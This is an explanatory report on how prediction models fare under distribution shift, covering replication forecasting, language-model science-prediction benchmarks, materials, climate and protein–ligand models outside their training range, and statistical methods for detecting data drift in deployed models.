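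The Center's partial explanation is that teams had trained on the earlier outcomes and may have expected a similar replication rate. If only the rate had changed, the prior correction for label shift would multiply the predicted odds by (0.46/0.54)/(0.55/0.45), or about 0.70, which would lower a forecast probability of 0.70 to about 0.62.

The lower rate alone cannot have worsened the Brier score much, though. If an event has a true probability of q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². An uncorrected forecast of 0.70 is about 0.08 too high, so it adds about 0.08², or 0.006, to the expected score, and no forecast adds more than about 0.008. The correction also barely changes the most confident forecasts, lowering 0.95 to 0.93. The change of subject to health behaviour may have altered how a claim's features relate to its chance of replicating, which would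 be concept shift.

Chance is another possibility, and the Center cautions against drawing strong conclusions about calibration from only 41 claims. A calibrated forecaster that gives half the claims a probability of 0.66 and the other half 0.34 has an AUROC of 0.66, the same as the median in round 2, and an expected Brier score of 0.224. It would fail to beat the benchmark of 0.25 about 3% of the time with 130 claims and about 12% of the time with 41. Among fifteen such forecasters, about two would be expected to miss the benchmark in round 3, whereas seven teams did. But all the teams forecast the same 41 claims, so a few surprising outcomes could have worsened many teams' scores at once. The Center promised a more thorough analysis for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have released one by 4 December.

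### SCORE's own machine assessments

The US military's research agency, DARPA, funded SCORE to find ways to assess the credibility of research, and the programme had already produced automated forecasts of its own. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, the University of Southern California, Pennsylvania State University and TwoSix Technologies each led a team that built automated systems. Two other teams collected forecasts from human experts.

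The automated systems used very different methods, including simulated prediction markets, models based on interpretable features of a paper, and analysis of the structure of its arguments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems reproduced the distribution of the experts' judgments moderately well but failed to distinguish replicable claims from non-replicable ones.

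This failure is weak evidence about distribution shift, because the developers had designed the systems to predict the experts' assessments and had only a limited set of replication outcomes. Systems designed this way also learn the experts' mistakes. Teams in the Predicting Replicability Challenge could train directly on replication outcomes, and the organisers report in their preprint that the best round 2 entries did as well as or better than earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on which claims are compared.

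### Laboratory experiments

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models, with web search switched off, to predict the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts prepared 405 tasks from papers published after 31 March 2025, describing each experiment without its result. The models had to choose between three or four options in 40% of the tasks, describe the outcome in their own words in 32%, and give a number within a range the experts considered acceptable in 28%. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were released in November and December 2025, so their training data may have included some of the results if it extended past March.

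Accuracy on Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard ranges from 14.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 25.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that guessed randomly on the multiple-choice tasks and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13% overall, so the weakest models did little better than that. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the free-form answers, including its own, but Sehwag and colleagues found no significant difference when GPT-5.2 did the grading.

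A separate group of human experts, each working in their own subfield, scored about 20%. This suggests that the tasks were hard, which is a good reason not to attribute the low scores to distribution shift, though it does not rule out a shift. A model trained on far more papers than any expert has read might have scored 35% on equally difficult experiments from before its cutoff, and a drop from 35% to 25% would be a real loss. *SciPredict* has no older tasks that could be used to check this.

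When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background knowledge selected by experts, accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average. The models had already learned more than 70% of this background, and restating that part still helped. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell. Missing background therefore seems to explain only a small part of the errors, and the models often failed to pick out the relevant facts from those they had learned.

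Models and experts differed far more in how well they could judge their own predictions. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each task's outcome without running the experiment. The experts were correct about 5% of the time on the tasks they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were correct about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

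A laboratory could therefore act on an expert's most confident predictions and run experiments for the rest, but it could not use a model's own ratings this way. Few of the experts' predictions can have been this reliable. If their accuracy was at least 5% at every rating and 20% overall, they gave the top rating to at most a fifth of their predictions.

However, the models were more accurate on tasks that the experts considered feasible. An expert's rating could help a laboratory decide when to trust a model, although an expert who is right 80% of the time on those tasks may not need the model's prediction. The models' poor self-assessment is a serious weakness for anyone using their predictions, but it is not evidence of distribution shift, because the models may judge their answers to familiar questions just as badly.

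Scale AI's leaderboard listed no later models in March 2026. A newer test, *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), appeared in November and covers twelve frontier models in thirteen configurations. The models work as agents with access to any resources they need and rank experimental conditions by expected outcome. On 100 public tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes, adjusted for differences between tasks, ranged from 0.227 to 0.478, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. These scores are not comparable with *SciPredict*'s percentages, so they do not show how much the models have improved. The benchmark also has 16 private tasks from unpublished laboratory experiments, whose answers an agent is less likely to find online.

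### Machine-learning experiments

Machine-learning experiments require few enough resources that testers can run new ones to create outcomes the models could not have read. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, did this in October with 288 ideas for changing the solutions to eight past data-science competitions. Three language models proposed and carried out the ideas, half intended to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change. The researchers discarded 19 ideas, mostly because of failed runs or unusable predictions.

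They expressed each change in standard deviations of the changes in its competition so that they could pool the eight competitions. In the table, R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change.

| | Direction right | R² | Slope of predicted on actual change | Slope of actual on predicted change |
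|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Roughly 43% of the ideas improved the score, so a forecaster that always predicted a fall would have been right at most 57% of the time, and all five models did better than that. Bansal and colleagues estimate that if Opus 5.5 chose the idea it predicted to be best from many, it would achieve about 70% of the gain from the actual best one. Its predictions were much better on some competitions than on others, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

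Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When the actual improvement was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5. But an unbiased forecaster would show the same pattern, because large changes are partly due to things that nobody could foresee, and a good forecaster leaves these out. If, for every predicted value, the average outcome equals the prediction, then the slope of predicted on actual change equals R². For Opus 5.5 that would be 0.49, and the actual slope was higher, at 0.61.

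People who use such predictions need the reverse relation, the slope of actual change on predicted change. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. The predictions were somewhat too large, so users should shrink them. Bansal and colleagues cite a study of social science experiments in which language models also overestimated effect sizes.

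The outcomes were new, but the competitions were old and had public leaderboards, so the models had probably read a good deal about them. This may be why they did fairly well. Each idea was also run only once, and Bansal and colleagues do not know how much of the unexplained variation is noise that no forecaster could predict.

*TasteVal* (2026), also from October, did estimate that limit. It asked models to predict the score of a machine-learning experiment, given the scores of earlier experiments in the same series. Their error was halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the estimated minimum for any forecaster.

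### Comparisons with familiar questions

Several studies have compared models' performance on old and new results, and some found no decline. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers published between 2000 and 2024. For each conclusion, the model chose between the true finding, its reverse and no relationship. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time. Its training data ended in October 2023, yet it was more accurate on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year.

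This is evidence against a sharp drop at the cutoff, but the model may have read some of the 2024 findings, because economists often circulate drafts years before a journal publishes them. The model also had to predict only the direction of an effect. If the journals seldom published null results, it could usually rule out "no effect" and be right nearly half the time by guessing between the other two options. Chen and colleagues also had no human or simple baseline to show whether the 2024 papers were easier to predict.

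The model answered each question 20 times, and its answers were usually consistent. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Across these two groups, about 80% of the answers were right, hardly more than the 78% overall, so a user would have learned little about whether an answer was right by seeing the model repeat it.

*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) made a more careful comparison in November. It scored several language models' rankings of possible drug targets against clinical trials that began before or after each model's cutoff. Without retrieval, the AUROC was 0.007 lower after the cutoff (95% confidence interval from 0.035 lower to 0.021 higher). To allow for a change in difficulty, the study also compared the models with a baseline that used only the history of past trials. Relative to that baseline, the models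 did 0.016 better after the cutoff, and this difference was not significant either.

Companies may announce a trial before a model's cutoff and start it afterwards, which could hide a drop in performance. But the study still found no sign of a drop when it left out the first year after each model's cutoff, where such trials are most likely. This is good evidence that time since the cutoff did little harm on this task. However, drug development changes slowly, and a trial usually follows years of published work on its target, so these questions may have been less new than they seem.

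Language models can also do well on new data when they receive examples. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) gave five language models 100 labelled cases from each of six datasets released after the models' training cutoffs. The models explained 76% to 90% of the variation in the outcomes, compared with 83% to 85% for the three best conventional machine-learning methods. Three of the datasets came from new experiments, and the other three recorded use of bicycle-hire and bus services that had published similar data for years. The result does not show how the models would have done without examples, which may not exist for an entirely new scientific question.

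A change of field can reduce a model's accuracy more than the passage of time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained small models to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. On new pairs of ideas about language processing, the trained Qwen3-8B was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. These ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the trained model's score is in-distribution.

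Mule and colleagues then tested both models on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, using papers from 2024 onwards. The small model scored 45.7%, a drop of 31 points, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, a drop of 15 points. GPT-5's drop suggests that the new pairs were harder. The 16-point difference between the drops is a rough estimate of how much the small model lost because its training pairs came from a different field. The estimate is rough because GPT-5 may also know some fields better than others. The papers from 2024 may predate the training cutoff of Qwen3-8B, which came out in 2025, so this is not a clean test of forecasting after the cutoff.

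The training helped on some unfamiliar questions. One of the small models scored 67.5% on 1,750 pairs from various fields that other researchers had assembled and that shared no ideas with the training data. An earlier system based on GPT-4.1, which could also retrieve papers, had scored 51.4%. But this small model often justified its choices superficially, for example by calling one idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Nearly all the trained models also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. Newer methods usually beat older ones on benchmarks, so this shortcut can raise a test score, but it does not help a researcher choose between two new ideas.

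## Models of materials, molecules and climate outside their training range

In physical data, a case can also belong to a category absent from the training data and still resemble the training examples. For instance, a compound may contain an element that appears nowhere in the training data, or a protein structure may have been released after the training cutoff. The model uses a representation of the case, a list of numbers that describes it, and these numbers may be close to those of many training examples. A case lies outside the support of the training distribution only if that distribution could not have produced its representation.

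Whether a case is outside a model's training range depends partly on how developers represent it. If no training compound contains magnesium, a model that receives each element's electronegativity and place in the periodic table can still treat a magnesium compound much like a calcium compound, but one that receives an unrelated code for every element has no basis for the comparison.

### Leaving out elements and crystal structures

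In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests. In each, they removed one group of materials from a database, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the removed group. They grouped the materials by element, by row or column of the periodic table, and by three increasingly broad categories of crystal symmetry. They used three databases, each holding between 76,000 and about a million materials, with properties calculated from quantum mechanics rather than measured in a laboratory.

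The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Two, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The others included ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, and LLM-Prop, a language model that takes a text description of the crystal. Li and colleagues scored them by R², which here means 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes. A perfect model scores 1, a model that predicts the test set's average for every material scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

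Most of the tests were easy. In the Materials Project database, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and XGBoost did so for 68%. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 on every left-out space group, the narrowest category of symmetry. A slight distortion can change a crystal's space group, so the training data still contain crystals similar to the removed ones. XGBoost also did well on a small dataset of about 1,200 structures made from six metals, scoring between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever metal was left out, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

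The clearest failures were on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN consistently predicted energies that were too high for hydrogen and oxygen compounds, although its predictions still correlated with the true values (0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen). A constant offset of one standard deviation reduces R² to 0 even for otherwise perfect predictions. Li and colleagues note that a simple linear correction can address such bias. The best linear correction would raise R² to the squared correlation, about 0.49 for hydrogen and 0.81 for oxygen, but fitting it requires some labelled compounds of the element missing from the training data.

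To find the source of the errors, Li and colleagues trained another model to predict them. Its corrections for these three elements depended far more on chemical composition than on crystal structure, which suggests that the learned relation between composition and energy did not hold for them. LLM-Prop did worst on most left-out elements despite its good score on a random split, probably because it treats each element's symbol as a separate token and gets no direct information about which elements are similar.

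They then measured how well the training data covered each test set. They took each material's representation, either from inside the neural network or from the descriptors given to the tree models, and placed all the materials on a two-dimensional map using UMAP, a method designed to keep similar materials together. They centered a small bell-shaped curve on every training material and added up the heights of these curves at each test material. If the total was below 0.001, they counted the test material as outside the training domain. The calculation doesn't require outcomes for the test materials, and unlike the convex hull, it can identify a gap in the middle of the data.

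| Left out of training | Test materials inside the training domain | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of the fifth row | 93% | Good |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% | Error lower than on a random split |
| Magnesium | 76% | Much worse on the 24% outside |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |

The oxygen result is the most informative because the same model succeeded on some oxygen compounds and failed on others. The density of similar training materials can explain that difference, but the absence of oxygen from the training data cannot. Density is still an imperfect guide to the error on any one material, because UMAP distorts distances, researchers must choose the threshold, and a model with a different representation would produce a different map.

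More training data reduced error only on the easier tests. Error on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew, but error on fluorine compounds rose as the set grew from 100 materials to 100,000. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 materials to a million made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. The model trained on the smaller set had errors centred near zero, and adding hydrogen-free data shifted predictions upwards. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training domain but leave the underlying cause open. Longer training had a similar effect. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then rose, while its error on familiar materials kept falling, so developers who monitored only a random test split would have trained for too long.

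Li and colleagues conclude that splitting training and test data by rules of thumb leads researchers to overestimate both how well models generalise and how much they gain from scale. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92% were inside the training domain, although other researchers had presented success on them as an emergent ability of large models. The evidence that more data can hurt performance is narrower, since it comes mainly from a few nonmetals.

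The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Random forest was the best or second-best model on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. But simple models do not always have this advantage, as the 2026 perovskite comparison of neural networks and tree-based models showed.

### Predicting a climate that has not occurred

Climate scientists know in advance that their models will be subject to distribution shift. Conventional climate models solve physical equations, which takes a lot of computation. An emulator is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce all or part of their output with less computation. Users want it to predict a warmer climate than the past and present ones available for training.

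Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, first measured how far the climate has already moved. They used monthly global averages of air temperature, atmospheric moisture, precipitation and the height of a mid-level pressure surface. They compared 1979–1988 with four later periods, up to 2025, using the energy distance:

ED = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

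X and X′ are random months from the early period, and Y and Y′ are random months from the later one. The formula compares distances between the periods with distances within them, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To test for a shift, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues shuffled the months between the periods 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a distance at least as large as the real one. The evidence of a shift grew stronger for later periods. Neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, so this test probably overstates the evidence somewhat, though the warming is not in doubt.

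Since nobody can test a climate emulator on the real climate of 2070, researchers have proposed training it on one season and testing it on another. They treat the change of season as covariate shift, because the weather differs but the laws of physics stay the same. To test this, they trained up to 200 small neural networks per region to predict precipitation. In three of four regions, the designs that did better across seasons also did better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. The relationship was unreliable where climate change had too little effect to separate good designs from bad ones. A future climate may also contain combinations of conditions that no past season has produced, which a seasonal test cannot cover.

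The main experiment used ClimSim, a ten-year simulation of a stable climate. The emulators predicted the effects of clouds and other processes too small for a global model's grid. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained seven designs on each of four seasons in each of four regions, with three random starting points, for 336 models in total. They tested every model on the three other seasons and calculated its relative error, L(s,t)/L(t,t). This is the ratio version of excess loss, so it also accounts for some seasons being harder to predict than others.

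The relative error grew with the energy distance in every region and for every design. The correlation between the distance and the logarithm of the relative error ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across the seven designs, so distance explained about 12% to 29% of the variation. This establishes a trend but is too weak to predict how well a given emulator will do in a given season.

Part of the remaining variation arises because the energy distance counts all inputs, including those that matter little for a particular output. Emulators trained on winter data predicted surface radiation better in spring than in autumn. Spring was further from winter overall, but closer in the temperatures that largely determine the radiation coming down from the atmosphere. For some cloud predictions in summer, emulators trained on autumn data did better than those trained on summer data, because the autumn data covered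 nearly the whole summer range.

In *Beyond In-Distribution Skill*, a poster for the European Geosciences Union's 2026 meeting, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner also compared large neural networks with a physical model of surface radiation that has only 38 adjustable coefficients. The physical model applies known equations and calculates radiation separately for clear and cloudy skies, using only the relevant inputs for each. They state that it "outperforms large neural networks out-of-distribution".

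Their longer paper supports a narrower claim. The physical model had the lowest relative error, which is a model's error in a new season divided by the error of the same model fitted to that season. But an ordinary network with 8.4 million parameters was still more accurate in every test season. A model that fits poorly everywhere can have a low relative error. For example, if the physical model's errors are 11 in a new season and 10 when fitted to that season, and the network's are 6 and 4, their relative errors are 1.1 and 1.5, yet the network is clearly the better choice. The physical model would be preferable only under a shift large enough to make it more accurate than the network, and the change of seasons was not that large.

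A compromise model kept the division into clear and cloudy skies but replaced the equations with four smaller networks. Its accuracy fell less than that of the other networks, and on familiar data it was considerably more accurate than the physical model. So far, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues have tried this only for radiation.

### Drug molecules in protein pockets

Many drugs are small molecules, or ligands, that fit into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3 take the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and predict the three-dimensional shape of the two together. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records each structure's release date, so testers can easily select structures released after a model's training cutoff. However, these newer structures may still resemble ones in the training data.

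Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, therefore sorted test cases by their similarity to the training data as well as by date. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they tested. They compared each complex with every training structure, multiplying the overlap between the two binding pockets by the overlap between the two ligands in position and chemical features. The highest product, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the complex's similarity score. They counted a prediction as a success if the ligand was within 2 ångströms (root-mean-square distance) of its true position and the contacts between protein and ligand were accurate.

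The success rate of all four models rose clearly with similarity. In the lowest band, with scores below 20, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports these results for 90 ligands:

| Model | Success rate, similarity 0–20 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% |

The standard errors are 4 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The paper's own addition, SoupFold, raised the three lower scores to between 24% and 29%, which is no better than AlphaFold3 alone.

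Complexes unlike the training data have little influence on an overall score. The Polaris version of the *Runs N' Poses* benchmark contains 2,073 complexes, of which only 76 are in the lowest similarity band and 477 have similarity scores of 80 or more. If a model failed on all 76 instead of succeeding on 29% of them, its overall success rate would fall by about one percentage point. In the original benchmark, three-quarters of the ligands had similarity scores above 50 even though every structure was newer than the training data, so a split by date alone tests mostly familiar complexes.

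Two comparisons by Škrinjar and colleagues together give good evidence that the models rely heavily on ligand positions seen in training. In the first, they gave a conventional docking program, which searches for a ligand's best position using an approximate physical score, the correct shape of the protein and the location of the pocket. It did about equally well in all similarity bands, which suggests that the unfamiliar complexes are not simply harder. In the second, they copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex. This came close to AlphaFold3's performance in the high-similarity bands, especially when only the ligand's position counted. Copying is not a usable prediction method, because choosing the best complex to copy required knowing the answer.

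As with hydrogen compounds, more data from familiar regions did not solve the problem. Boltz-2, a successor to one of the four models, had a later training cutoff, June 2023, which made more than 25,000 additional archive entries available. More of the test cases resembled its training data, but it did no better than its predecessor on the cases that didn't. Walters notes in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that two later models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3, also do poorly on complexes unlike their training data.

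A large test published in October 2026 seems to contradict this. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues compared predictions with 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. AlphaFold3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how similar a ligand was to those in its training data.

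The two findings are compatible if the Mac1 ligands were more similar to earlier examples than their chemical structures suggest. Up to 326 structures of the same protein with other ligands, from the same laboratory, were public before the models' cutoffs, so the pocket was familiar. Kim and colleagues also measured similarity by chemical structure alone, whereas the Runs N' Poses score includes the ligand's position. A chemically unusual ligand can still bind in a familiar position, and many of the Mac1 ligands form the same few contacts with the protein. The Mac1 result is more relevant to a chemist developing drugs against a well-studied protein, but it is weak evidence of how the models would perform on a new pocket or an unfamiliar ligand position.

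### When physical constraints help

A constraint helps a model outside its training range if the constraint still holds there. The straight line fitted earlier to y = x² between 0 and 1 had a mean squared error of 1.34 between 1 and 2. If the developers had known that the outcome was proportional to x², they would have fitted only one coefficient, and their error on the new range would have been zero.

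If the measuring instrument saturates, the recorded outcome stays at 1 for every x above 1. The quadratic model then has a mean squared error of 2.53 on the new range, compared with 0.19 for the straight line, and no held-out test on the old range could have revealed this risk.

The 38-coefficient climate model contains both kinds of assumption. One of its equations is the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which the radiation from a surface is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Warming from 288 to 291 kelvin therefore increases the radiation by about 4%, and the model can calculate this without any data from 291 kelvin. But the coefficients that relate humidity and cloud to the atmosphere's emissivity were fitted to past data, and these simplified relations may not hold in another climate.

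In molecular prediction, a constraint can also be correct but insufficient. Nearly a quarter of the predictions in Škrinjar and colleagues' test placed ligand atoms impossibly close to the protein. Boltz-1x, a modified version of Boltz-1, uses approximate physical forces to steer its predictions away from such errors, and it removed most of them. But its success rate was no higher than Boltz-1's, and it still did worse on unfamiliar complexes. Ruling out impossible positions does not identify the right one, because many positions are physically possible.

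Rigid docking assumes that the protein has a known, fixed shape. If the shape is right, docking works on complexes that co-folding models get wrong. If a few side chains are out of place, it often fails. When Škrinjar and colleagues used protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold3, docking accuracy also declined on unfamiliar complexes. On Mac1, a docking program that used one fixed structure placed only 40% of the ligands correctly. Co-folding does not assume a fixed shape, yet AlphaFold3 predicted only 4 of 19 cases in which part of the protein's backbone had twisted, and none of 20 in which a loop had opened.

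### Whether uncertainty estimates widen

A model's stated uncertainty should grow as cases become less familiar, but standard methods do not ensure this. With unlimited training data, the usual 95% prediction interval for the straight line in the example is about ±0.15 everywhere, even at x = 2, where the line predicts 1.83 and the true value is 4. With less data, the interval would widen away from the training range, but only to reflect doubt about the line's slope and position, because the calculation assumes that the relation is a straight line.

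Co-folding models produce a confidence score with each prediction. Škrinjar and colleagues tested one such score, ipTM, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in each similarity band. Its ability to distinguish them did not clearly worsen as similarity fell. But a high score is still less reliable for an unfamiliar complex, because fewer of the predictions are correct to begin with. For example, a threshold might accept 75% of correct predictions and 25% of incorrect ones. If 80% of all predictions are correct, 92% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 29% are correct, as for AlphaFold3 in the lowest band, the figure drops to 55%. The best thresholds also ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, so users cannot reuse one model's threshold for another.

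Agreement among repeated predictions is a better signal of accuracy. Co-folding models start from random noise, so they can produce a different structure on each run. Broster, Popovic and colleagues examined sets of 25 predictions from seven models on the Runs N' Poses benchmark in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). When all 25 were correct, the ligand positions differed by an average of 0.30 ångströms, compared with 3.11 when all were wrong. Correct predictions must agree to some extent because they all lie close to the true position, but wrong ones could have agreed just as well and usually did not.

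Broster and colleagues turned this into a score. For each prediction, they take the distances to the three most similar of the other 24, cap each at 2 ångströms and divide by 2. The score for the whole set is one minus the average of these values, so identical predictions score 1 and widely scattered ones score 0. The score distinguished correct top-ranked predictions from incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for ipTM. It was also more informative than measures of similarity to the training data, including the one that requires the true ligand position. It can be calculated from repeated runs alone, without the training data or an experiment.

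Agreement among a model's repeated predictions can mislead, because the model may return the same wrong answer every time. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers altered proteins to fill the binding site so that the ligand no longer fit. The models still placed the ligand there with high confidence.

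## Detecting drift in the data of a deployed model

Confidence scores and repeated predictions help with one case at a time, but the operators of a deployed model see many cases and can also compare recent ones with earlier ones. In medicine, few seem to plan for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

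### What telemetry can record

Each layer of telemetry can reveal some problems and miss others:

| Layer | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and missing values | New patient groups, changed units, a test result that no longer arrives | A changed relation between inputs and outcome |
| Device and software versions | The date and likely cause of a sudden change | Changes in the patients themselves |
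| Output scores | Input changes that affect the predictions | Changes that the model ignores or that cancel out |
| User overrides | Cases where users disagree with the model | Errors that users accept |
| Delayed outcomes | Actual errors and loss of calibration | Everything more recent than the delay |

Missing values are worth counting separately. If a new record system stops passing on a laboratory result, the software may fill the gap with an average value, and the model will keep producing plausible predictions. A daily count of missing fields would show the fault at once. A change of units is also easy to see. For example, the recorded value of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, becomes about 88 times as large when a laboratory switches from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre.

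Version records matter most when an outside company controls the model. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology examination twice, several months apart, and its answers differed 25.5% of the time. Data drift cannot explain the difference because the questions were identical. The company may have changed the model, or the model's answers may vary from one run to the next. Operators can separate these explanations by repeating a fixed set of questions both on the same day and months apart.

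Overrides are harder to interpret, because a rise may mean that the model has become worse or that new staff trust it less. Even when the rate is low, users may be relying on the model too much to notice its mistakes.

Outcomes are the most informative data for detecting drift, but they take the longest to arrive. Jones and Farrow (2025) point out in *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* that labels for a diagnostic model may require staff to follow patients for years and order tests beyond normal care. The model can also alter the outcomes. If a high-risk prediction leads to extra care that prevents a readmission, the prediction will look wrong in the record.

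### Comparing a recent window with a reference window

Monitoring of inputs or outputs usually has four steps:

1. Operators choose a reference window. Validation data show how far current cases differ from those on which developers tested the model, while a stable period after launch shows what has changed since then.
2. They reduce each case to a few numbers, such as selected variables, an embedding or the model's output score. With more dimensions, a test needs more cases to detect the same change. But operators cannot see a change in anything that the reduction discards.
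3. They calculate a distance between the reference window and a recent one.
4. They set a threshold that the distance would rarely exceed if nothing had changed. One way is to shuffle the cases between the windows, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues did with months of climate data, and take the distance that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the distributions of a single variable. Let F₀(x) be the share of reference cases with a value of x or less, and F₁(x) the same share of recent cases. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

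D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

For windows of n₀ and n₁ cases, the threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36·√((n₀ + n₁)/(n₀·n₁)).

Suppose 50% of the reference patients have low risk scores, 30% medium and 20% high, and the recent shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The share of patients with low scores has fallen by 10 percentage points, so D is at least 0.10. With 1,000 patients in each window, the threshold is 0.061 and the change is significant. With 100 in each, the threshold is 0.19, and a D of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

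Maximum mean discrepancy can compare many variables at once. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two cases:

MMD² = E[k(X,X′)] + E[k(Y,Y′)] − 2·E[k(X,Y)]

X and X′ are random reference cases, and Y and Y′ are random recent ones. The formula is like the energy distance in the climate study, but it uses similarities instead of distances. For suitable kernels, it too is zero only when the distributions are identical.

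Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect changes that tests on single variables miss. Suppose half the reference patients have both a fever and an antibiotic prescription, and the other half have neither. In the recent window, half have only a fever and half have only a prescription. Each variable is still present in 50% of patients, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on either one detects no change. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two patients coded as 0s and 1s, the average similarity is 0.684 within each window and 0.607 between them. MMD² is therefore about 0.15. The measure's usefulness depends on the kernel. Dolin and colleagues advise choosing the kernel without looking at the data under test, since tuning it on those data would bias the result.

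Jones and Farrow checked each new patient separately, using a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training cases. They set it to treat about 1% of those cases as outliers. Their data described cell nuclei from breast tumours. To imitate drift, they simulated patients whose average nucleus sizes were centred just below the smallest and just above the largest in the data. The method flagged 99.7% of the simulated patients when they varied little and 91.5% when they varied most.

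Such a check can warn about an individual patient, but Jones and Farrow tested it only on simulated patients near the edge of the data. It would probably miss a change in the mix of familiar cases, like the one in the earlier worked example.

### The population stability index

Banks often monitor their credit models with the population stability index. Operators sort cases into bins and compare the share eᵢ of reference cases in each bin with the share aᵢ of recent ones:

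PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

For the risk scores above, the calculation is

(0.40 − 0.50)·ln(0.40/0.50) + (0.30 − 0.30)·ln(0.30/0.30) + (0.30 − 0.20)·ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.063

The index is a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. By the customary rule, developers take no action if the value is below 0.10, investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model if it is higher. A shift of 0.063 therefore requires no action.

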